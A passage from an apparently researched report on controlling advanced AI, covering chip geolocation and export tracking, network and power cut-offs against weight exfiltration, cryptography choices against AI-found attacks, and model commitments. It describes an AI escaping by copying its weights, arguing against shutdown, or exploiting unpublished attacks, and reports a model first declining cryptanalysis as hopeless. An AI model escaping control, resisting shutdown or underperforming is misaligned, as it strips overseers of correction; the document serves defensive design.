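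To ensure that the answer comes from the right chip, the server sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a key stored inside it. This prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance or giving it in the chip's place. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer. A quick answer therefore shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence".

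The guarantee fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. It also fails if someone takes over the trusted server or tampers with its clock.

The method locates a chip more precisely when the nearest server is closer. In tests on two rented accelerators, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one to within 79 km, in a region with many servers, and the other to within 298 km, where the nearest server was farther away. These chips didn't offer the usual cryptographic identity, so the method recognised them by a physical fingerprint, which gives a weaker guarantee.

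Detours and congestion on the network add delay, which the formula converts into extra distance. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that also calculate the chip's most likely position. This estimate is more precise but easier to manipulate, because an owner can shift it by delaying some answers and not others. Added delay only enlarges the circles, so the chip is still inside them.

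### Tracking exported chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

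In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips. It uses the security functions of recent processors and estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World reported before the release. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign AI cloud providers to use the software so that the US Commerce Department can audit where their chips are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

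That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years. Since customers install the software themselves, one who plans to resell the chips can switch it off. If the software stopped responding, that would be a reason to send an inspector, but by then the chips could be in another country.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking, but it was not yet law as of early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

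Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Periodic inspections would count as such a mechanism, so the act does not necessarily require signals from every chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide things, and argues that the visits should be random.

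The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the most thorough comparison of the options in September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals, or pings, met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings still have serious limitations, and CSET recommends a small number of inspections alongside them. The simulations only compare the two methods with each other, and Feldgoise considers it unknowable how much smuggling either would deter.

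### Objections to tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) provides stronger evidence than these private remarks, noting that a rudimentary version already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. Fleet Intelligence now applies the same principle. The basic method is therefore hard to call infeasible, although nobody has shown that it works against determined smugglers at scale.

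Cost is not a strong objection either. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Transformer, the institute estimated that a network of 100 to 500 dedicated servers would cost $25,000 per server per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, the hardware of Colossus alone cost $7 billion.

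Mark Dalton argues in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that connecting a chip's trusted execution environment to the network creates a new way in for attackers. This environment, where the chip would sign its answers, is the protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operator. He adds that attackers could flood the servers with traffic or manipulate delays, and that smugglers could keep chips where the estimates are ambiguous.

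The worry about the protected part is reasonable, and only careful design and outside testing can settle it. Flooding a server or adding delay does less damage than it seems to, because it can leave a chip unverified but cannot make a distant chip look close. Locations can be ambiguous near borders, where a circle of 79 km may cover two countries, and resolving this takes more servers nearby or an inspector.

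Foreign customers may also suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company has hidden functions. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about back doors, which the company denies having. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and inform the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Measuring a delay also doesn't require access to customers' data or a way to switch the chip off. But a foreign buyer would still have to trust that the software Nvidia supplies does only what the system needs.

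A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and supporters have no good answer to this objection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign data centres supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. Even a perfect location system would report all those chips as being where they should be. The US government addressed this separately in November 2026, with a rule that caps how much computing Chinese firms may rent.

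The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that tracking works best against large-scale smuggling, since a smuggler would have to extract a separate key from every chip, though it accepts that software is easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware. The act itself provides no way to disable a diverted chip once the system finds it, as Infobae points out. Foster intends to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to run.

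### Pulling the plug

Someone inside the building can more simply use a switch that physically disconnects the network cable or the electricity supply. This works whatever the software does, provided that no software controls the switch. A power switch also has to sit between the machines and any backup batteries or generators, which would otherwise keep them running. Cutting the power stops the model but leaves its weights in storage, so anyone who restores the power can start it again.

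The amount of data that leaves before operators cut the connection equals the speed of the line multiplied by the time they take to notice and act. If they take five minutes, a 1 Gbit/s line carries out 37.5 gigabytes, or nearly 4% of a one-terabyte model. A 100 Gbit/s line carries out the whole model in 80 seconds, while a 1 Mbit/s line carries out only 37.5 megabytes in five minutes. A slow line therefore gives operators time to disconnect it before much of the model has left.

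Five minutes may be optimistic, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side eight days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began in July 2026. In eight days, a 1 Gbit/s line could send out 86 copies of the model, while the 30,000 bit/s line could send out 2.6 gigabytes.

A cut-off cannot stop a copy of an AI that is already somewhere else. Eight suitable accelerators are enough to run a copy, and they could be in any of thousands of buildings. The operators there may not know what they are hosting, or may want to keep it. The cut-off therefore has to take effect before the first complete copy leaves, because stopping the AI after that is a task for police or diplomats.

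The people who can shut the AI down may also hesitate. At Colossus's price per chip, the hardware of the 70,000-accelerator data centre costs about $2.5 billion. Spread over four years, that is $1.7 million for each idle day, not counting lost customers. If hospitals or banks depend on the model, a shutdown could hurt people, and after several false alarms people will be reluctant to order another. The AI could also argue against being shut down, and AI systems have already been more persuasive than champion debaters.

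A designer can make timely disconnection more likely by making it easy to disconnect the system and hard to reconnect it. Any one of several guards could be allowed to cut the connection without asking, while restoring it might require three of them to agree. The connection could also stay on only while people keep renewing their consent, and cut off automatically if they do nothing. Both arrangements make it easier for a saboteur or a nervous employee to stop the service. The owner has to accept that risk in advance, and an owner who refuses probably won't disconnect the system in time.

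## Choosing cryptography against an AI that can find new attacks

A switch that restores a data centre's connection only when three guards agree has to distinguish the guards' messages from forgeries. Chips that report their location need signatures for the same reason. Wang and colleagues argue that cryptography can protect such messages even from an AI of infinite intelligence, because the only way to break it would be to try every possible key. Trying every key of a sensible length is infeasible, but nobody has proved that an attacker has to do it, and mathematicians already know much faster methods for some of the most common kinds of cryptography.

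### The price of trying every key

The estimate of 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> years for guessing a 256-bit key depends on the speed of today's processors, but physics also sets a minimum on the energy that any ordinary computer uses, however well designed. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

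A program that tries keys in order has to keep count. If it erases only one bit per step, counting to 2<sup>128</sup> takes about 270 terawatt-hours, not including the energy needed to test the keys. The 100 MW data centre would need 310 years to use that much electricity. Real chips use far more energy per step. Even if every useful operation tested one key, the data centre's 70,000 accelerators would need 385 billion years to go through all the 128-bit keys. Counting to 2<sup>256</sup> takes about 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun gives off in its ten-billion-year life.

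Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, could count using a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. The limit also applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps enough information to run backwards. Nobody has built a large reversible computer, and one would still have to go through every step, so the search would take just as long.

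A large enough quantum computer could find one key among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. That is 2<sup>64</sup> steps for a 128-bit key and 2<sup>128</sup> for a 256-bit key. At a billion steps per second, an optimistic speed, 2<sup>64</sup> steps take 585 years. A million machines would finish only a thousand times sooner, but that is still just seven months. For a 256-bit key, the same million machines would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years. Bennett and others proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm does substantially better than Grover's if it can only try keys and check whether they work.

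### Why an attacker may not have to

The figures for energy and time all assume that an attacker has no mathematical shortcut for finding a cipher's key. A shortcut could greatly reduce the number of tries needed. For example, a bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 settings, but a thief who feels a click whenever a dial reaches the right digit needs at most 30 tries. To be sure that the figures apply to a cipher, someone would have to prove that it has no such shortcut.

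Wang and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only while the keys stay secret and the underlying assumptions remain valid. They assume that it is hard to factor large numbers, to compute discrete logarithms (working backwards from the result of a repeated multiplication) and to solve the corresponding problem on elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together. Attacks faster than exhaustive search already exist for all three problems. A method from the 1970s recovers a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 2<sup>128</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key for RSA, the best-known system based on factoring, takes only about 2<sup>112</sup> steps. Both attacks are still out of reach for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer would break both systems quickly using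 an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. The exhaustive-search estimate for a 256-bit key therefore applies to a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for which nobody has published a significant shortcut, but not to the systems that Wang and colleagues chose as their foundation.

The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether shortcuts exist in general. If a computer can quickly check a solution, such as a completed Sudoku, can it always find one quickly too? Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect the answer is no, but that nobody knows where a proof should start. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, explains in Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that if the answer were yes, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though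 not necessarily in practice. The shortcut might be too slow to use.

A proof that P and NP differ would not prove that today's ciphers are secure. It would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, but a cipher needs a problem that is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. It would also leave open whether factoring is hard.

### The claimed proof about VP and VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had posed in 1979. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can work out the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody has found a fast general method for the permanent, despite its similar formula. The conjecture is that no fast general method for the permanent exists that uses only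 arithmetic, such as addition and multiplication.

The proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version passed three independently written checkers, but nobody had documented a full check by human mathematicians. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford said the work might bring an answer to P versus NP closer, though probably only with new approaches.

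If the result holds, it shows that AI can help prove that problems are hard as well as find ways around them. It rules out a shortcut, so it doesn't break any encryption. But it doesn't prove that P and NP differ, and it doesn't show that any cipher is secure, because common ciphers don't rely on the permanent and an attacker can use operations other than arithmetic on polynomials.

### Tools that need no hardness assumption

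A few tools avoid the problem altogether. One is the one-time pad, which can hide a PIN by adding secret random digits to it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. Protecting the one-terabyte model this way would take a terabyte of random digits, which someone would have to deliver securely beforehand and never use again.

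Secret sharing divides a secret among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it together. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three guards should be able to recover it. The dealer works with the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around to 0 after 10, and picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*.

- The first guard receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 12, or 1 after wrapping around.
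- The second receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 17, or 6.
- The third receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 22, or 0.

Two guards can draw the line through their points and read the secret, 7, at *x* = 0. One guard alone learns nothing about it, because for each of the 11 possible secrets exactly one slope fits his point. To require three guards, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. A real system uses numbers of 128 bits or more.

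When a secret is split into shares held by several guards, an AI cannot compute it from too few shares, but it might persuade or bribe enough guards to reveal theirs. The whole secret is also on one machine whenever the guards combine their shares, so that machine needs protection too.

A one-time authentication code protects a message from forgery. The sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, and the sender attaches the tag *a* × *m* + *b* to a message *m*. With the same clock of 11 numbers, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the message 2 gets the tag 10. A forger who sees this message and its tag needs the tag 8 to send the message 5 instead, but to him all 11 tags are equally likely. On a clock of about 2<sup>128</sup> numbers, his chance is roughly 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> per attempt, whatever computer he has. If the sender reuses *a* and *b* for a second message, the forger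 has two equations with two unknowns and can solve them.

### What these tools cannot do

Information-theoretic tools all depend on secrets that people have shared in advance, and this rules them out for several jobs that AI controls need:

- They cannot provide a signature that anyone can check but only one party can make. With an authentication code, whoever can check a tag can also forge one, so an inspector could fake a chip's report and the owner could accuse him of it.
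- They cannot let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can hear.
- They cannot give a huge file a short public fingerprint that nobody could match with another file. There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so matching files exist, and an unlimited attacker would find them.

A regulator who wants to recognise an approved model, or check reports from thousands of chips, therefore has to accept some hardness assumption, but the designer can choose which one.

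### Ranking the assumptions

The table lists the tools from the weakest assumption to the strongest, so those near the top are least exposed to a new discovery.

| Tool | What has to be true | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pads, secret sharing, one-time codes | The secret numbers are random and stay secret | Secret material delivered in advance |
| AES with 256-bit keys; hash functions such as SHA-256 | No shortcut exists in a design with little mathematical structure | Almost nothing, but users of a cipher must already share a key |
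| Hash-based signatures | The hash function holds | Signatures of about 8 to 50 kilobytes |
| Unstructured lattices | Nobody can quickly solve random equations with small errors | Public keys of about 16 kilobytes |
| Structured lattices (ML-KEM and ML-DSA) | The same, even if the equations follow a pattern | Public keys of about 1 to 3 kilobytes |
| Factoring and elliptic curves | No fast method exists for ordinary computers, and nobody has a large quantum computer | Public keys of about 32 to 400 bytes |

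Ciphers and hash functions scramble data through many rounds of simple steps. Their designers try to leave no neat mathematical relationship that an attacker could use. Factoring and elliptic curves have many such relationships, which make public keys possible but also give an attacker more to explore.

Hash-based signatures need only a hash function. To sign a single "yes" or "no", a guard first picks two long random numbers and publishes the hash of each. He later reveals the first number to answer "yes" or the second to answer "no". Anyone can check his answer by hashing the revealed number and comparing the result with the published hash, but a forger would have to find a number that gives the other published hash. To sign a longer message, the guard hashes it to 256 bits and uses one pair of numbers per bit. The signature is then 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve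 signature. Each set of pairs is safe for only one message, so the methods in use combine a huge number of sets under one public key.

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. If 3*x* + 5*y* = 47 and 2*x* + *y* = 15, anyone can work out that *x* is 4 and *y* is 7. With hundreds of unknowns, arithmetic that wraps around, and results that may each be off by one or two, the errors grow as the equations are combined, and no known method finds the secret in a feasible time. The name comes from the equivalent problem of finding the nearest point in a regular grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions. In an unstructured lattice all the coefficients are random, while in a structured one many equations are shifted copies of others, so the public key needs to contain only a few.

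NIST based its main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, on structured lattices because the resulting schemes are small and fast. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA makes signatures. Kyber's designers, whose scheme is behind ML-KEM, wrote in their security analysis that the best known attacks did not use the lattices' structure, as the cr.yp.to blog noted in June 2026.

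RSA's place at the bottom of the table is debatable. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for much longer than on lattices, so RSA has the better record against ordinary computers. It ranks last because Shor's algorithm is already known and would break it on a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

### The attacks of July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, was the first strong evidence of how well an AI can search for shortcuts. It describes attacks by the model Claude Mythos Preview on a proposed signature scheme and on simplified versions of several ciphers.

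| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of the scheme | 2<sup>64</sup> steps | 2<sup>38</sup> steps |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | A method that needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | 2<sup>98</sup> pairs of messages and 2<sup>86</sup> steps | Fewer than 2<sup>30</sup> messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |

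HAWK was one of nine remaining candidates in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security relies on a lattice whose exact shape is supposed to be hard to recover. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would permit an attack, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one. This makes the smallest version 67 million times easier to attack, and the full attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

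The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

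Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and posted it to NIST's public mailing list in July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the post. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but removed most of its appeal. According to NIST's slides for the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), NIST mainly wanted alternatives to structured lattices, and any lattice scheme would have to perform much better than the existing ones or offer substantial extra security.

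The attack on AES poses no danger. It covers only 7 of the 10 rounds and requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choice, or about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> terabytes of data. Claude improved the attack by finding a way to recognise useful entries in a large table without first guessing a value with 256 possibilities. A gain of 200 to 800 times is equivalent to shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits.

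The AES attack is also much harder to check because nobody can run it, whereas anyone can test the HAWK attack on a random key. Claude produced the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers, who are not cryptographers by training, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality. Anthropic expects that human checkers will soon be unable to keep up.

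Claude at first declined to work on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on such a well-studied cipher. It started looking for new ideas only after a researcher told it that models tend to give up too early. A tester who accepted the first answer would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the work. This is a reason to distrust claims that a given AI can't find attacks.

The results fit the ranking fairly well, since the attacks weakened the new, highly structured scheme far more than the old, well-studied cipher. They are a small sample, though, and the company chose which ones to publish. The $100,000 spent on the search is also modest. The hardware of the 70,000-accelerator data centre costs that much every 85 minutes, so an AI that controlled the data centre could devote far more computing to the search.

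### The lattice papers of 30 November

Four months later Anthropic published four papers on lattices produced by an unreleased version of Claude. One describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than existing methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For real keys it is far slower. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which it said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

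Outside specialists saw the papers before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, found that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even at the lowest security levels of the two standards (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). 2<sup>1000</sup> has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The group found no new attack using ordinary computers and no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

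Some news copies dropped the superscript in 2<sup>1000</sup>. One copy of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the attack needs a quantum computer with at least "21000" quantum bits, which sounds like a machine somebody might build. Martin gives 2<sup>1000</sup> as the number of operations, not quantum bits.

The proofs need further checking. Lean has verified them against formal statements of the results, but only AI models have compared those statements with the papers' claims, and the group calls its assessment initial. The group expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but considers it an open question whether the attack could ever become practical.

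Two members of the group were reassuring about current systems when they spoke to Fortune, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned that stopping the move to post-quantum methods would leave organisations with RSA, which takes far fewer quantum resources to break. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was less comfortable and told NPR that cryptography is in a period of "enormous volatility".

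For a designer, how much computation the attack needs matters less than its use of the lattice's structure, which earlier attacks had not exploited effectively. ML-KEM's smaller keys depend on that structure, so they may come with a risk that FrodoKEM avoids by using unstructured lattices, though nobody can yet say how large that risk is.

### What governments know and have not told

On 2 December the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The statement doesn't name the systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies expect such AI capabilities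 to spread to criminals and hostile states.

The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and to find and remove several widely used algorithms that it has not approved for those networks. It did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken those algorithms. It kept the lattice standards unchanged and suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. An executive order from June had already required the most important federal systems to change how they establish keys by 2030 and how they handle signatures by 2031.

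Public accounts of what the companies found rest only on anonymous sources and guesswork. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) suspects that they found a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves that the NSA has long known about. He points out that the agency's 2015 stopgap list leaves those curves out. Nobody has confirmed his theory, and the omission is weak evidence for it, because an agency could also drop a shorter key out of ordinary caution.

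The rumours that AI had broken RSA have even less support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that Aaronson wrote on his blog in late November that he had heard of a fast factoring method at one or both companies, and later struck the comment out. Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) reports that Elon Musk repeated a similar rumour and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim. Martin calls the social media claims false, and by early December nobody had published such an attack.

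The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The argument for caution is that somebody could steal a new attack from the company that found it, a danger CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also raises. But Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would justify trusting it.

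For schemes not yet in use, Vaikuntanathan has the stronger argument. HAWK's designers had time to withdraw it before anyone depended on it. For deployed systems, keeping an attack secret can allow time for repairs, but it also weakens an argument that all cryptography relies on: a method is probably sound if many able people have tried to break it and nobody has reported success. Some may now have succeeded without reporting it. The AI that finds an unpublished attack could also be the first AI to use it, inside the data centre that the cryptography is meant to secure.

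### What to choose

The simplest precaution is to use a long symmetric key, a secret that both sides share. If a future discovery halved the effective length of a 128-bit key, 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities would remain. At 1,000 operations per attempt, the data centre could try them all in 11 minutes. A 256-bit key would still leave 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, which would take the same data centre 385 trillion years to try. The longer key adds very little computation, so there is little reason to use a shorter one.

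A data centre can also avoid public-key cryptography in places where the internet can't. A web browser has to agree on a key with a site it has never contacted, but a technician can install a shared key in two machines in the same building. Separate 256-bit keys for the 70,000 accelerators take up about two megabytes. The security of communication inside the building then depends only on a cipher and a hash function, as long as the machine that stores the keys is safe.

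Some commands are short and rare enough to authenticate without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. To restore the network connection, a guard room could send messages with one-time authentication codes. A million codes, each with two 128-bit numbers, fit into 32 megabytes. Even an AI with unlimited computing power would then have at most about a 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of forging a restart command at each attempt, provided that the numbers are random and no copy leaks. The owner could encrypt the stored weights with a 256-bit AES key, divided among five officers so that three must cooperate to recover it.

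For messages to and from outsiders, the review group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. To set up a shared key, two computers can run both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, then hash the two results. An eavesdropper has to break both. The elliptic curve still protects the data if an AI finds a fast attack on ML-KEM's structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers, and ML-KEM still protects it if someone builds a large quantum computer. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm.

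This pair fails if both events happen, and AI research could make either happen sooner. A designer who can accept larger messages could add an unstructured lattice scheme or mix in a secret key delivered by courier. With signatures, the receiver must require both to be valid. A program that accepts either one is weaker than each scheme alone, because a forger can attack whichever is easier to break.

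Encryption has to be strong from the first day, because an attacker can record encrypted weights as they are sent to another site and decrypt them once a new method is found. CBS News calls this "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". Upgrading the encryption later won't protect the recorded copy. Signature schemes usually leave more time to respond, since people can stop accepting a scheme once they know it is weak.

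The exception is a signature key that a manufacturer builds into a chip to check the first program it runs, because replacing the key may mean replacing the chip. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA wants operators to prioritize quantum-resistant protection for these keys. Hash-based signatures suit them best. A chip checks its software so rarely that even a 50-kilobyte signature is no burden, and the check stays secure unless someone breaks the hash function, which most other parts of the system rely on anyway.

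These choices concern the mathematics, but the programs that carry it out can also have flaws. Before it attacked HAWK and AES, Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. Those flaws were programming errors, and a 256-bit key gives no protection if an error lets the attacker read the key. A designer should therefore prefer a small, simple library that specialists can examine completely, even if a larger one is faster.

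## Committing to a model and proving what was run

Suppose a regulator has approved the one-terabyte model in the 100 MW data centre and wants to check a year later that the owner still runs the same one, but the owner refuses to hand over a copy. A cryptographic commitment to the weights fixes which model the owner must run without revealing it to the regulator, and a proof can show that each answer came from the committed model.

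### Hiding and binding

The owner commits to data *m* by computing *c* = H(*r*, *m*), the hash of *m* and a long random number *r*, and opens the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*, which prevents rivals from testing their guesses about the model. It is binding if the owner cannot find different data that give the same *c*, whatever random number he uses. This prevents him from having a harmless model approved and later presenting another as the original.

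No commitment can both hide *m* and bind its owner against unlimited computing power. Suppose *m* is either "yes" or "no". If *c* hides the answer perfectly, some random number turns "yes" into *c* and another turns "no" into *c*. Otherwise, a reader who tried every number could rule out one of the answers. But an owner with unlimited computing power can find both numbers and open the commitment either way. If only one answer fits *c*, the owner is bound to it, but a reader with unlimited computing power can find out which one it is.

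The designer therefore has to choose which property will rest on a hardness assumption. For secrets, that property should usually be binding, because a competitor can store *c* and attack it decades later, while the owner can cheat only while people still rely on the commitment. With a 256-bit hash and a 512-bit random number, every possible *m* fits *c* in about 2<sup>256</sup> ways if the hash function behaves like a random one, so even unlimited computing reveals almost nothing about *m*. Binding then depends on the hash function, and the best general attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps because the owner can cheat with any two inputs that have the same hash.

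### A fingerprint for a trillion weights

To check a plain hash of the model, a verifier needs the whole one-terabyte file. A Merkle tree lets the owner prove what a small part of the file contains. The owner cuts the file into about 240 million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each block. The owner then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single 32-byte hash remains. This takes 28 levels, because 2<sup>28</sup>, about 268 million, is the first power of two larger than the number of blocks. The owner publishes only the final hash, called the root.

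To prove that a block belongs to the model, the owner reveals the block and the 28 neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, which take up 896 bytes at 32 bytes each. The regulator hashes the block, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the published root. Changing a single weight changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, so a forger would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

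The owner builds the tree once per model. At one gigabyte per second this takes about 17 minutes, and the hashes fill about 16 gigabytes. To keep the weights secret, the owner also has to add a separate random number to each block, as in any commitment.

### Turning a run into equations

The root fixes the weights but doesn't show which model produced a given answer. For that, the owner has to prove that the committed weights, a certain prompt and a certain random seed lead to exactly this answer. The seed matters because models usually pick their words partly at random. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves this for whole replies. It works roughly as follows:

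1. The owner runs the model and records every intermediate number.
2. Software expresses the run as equations. Each multiplication or addition becomes an equation between recorded numbers. For functions that are not simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the owner has to show that each input and output appear together in a table fixed beforehand.
3. The owner commits to all the recorded numbers before he knows how they will be checked.
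4. Random numbers combine the equations into a few. If even one original equation is false, the combined ones are almost certainly false too.
5. The owner opens the commitment at the few places needed to check the combined equations.

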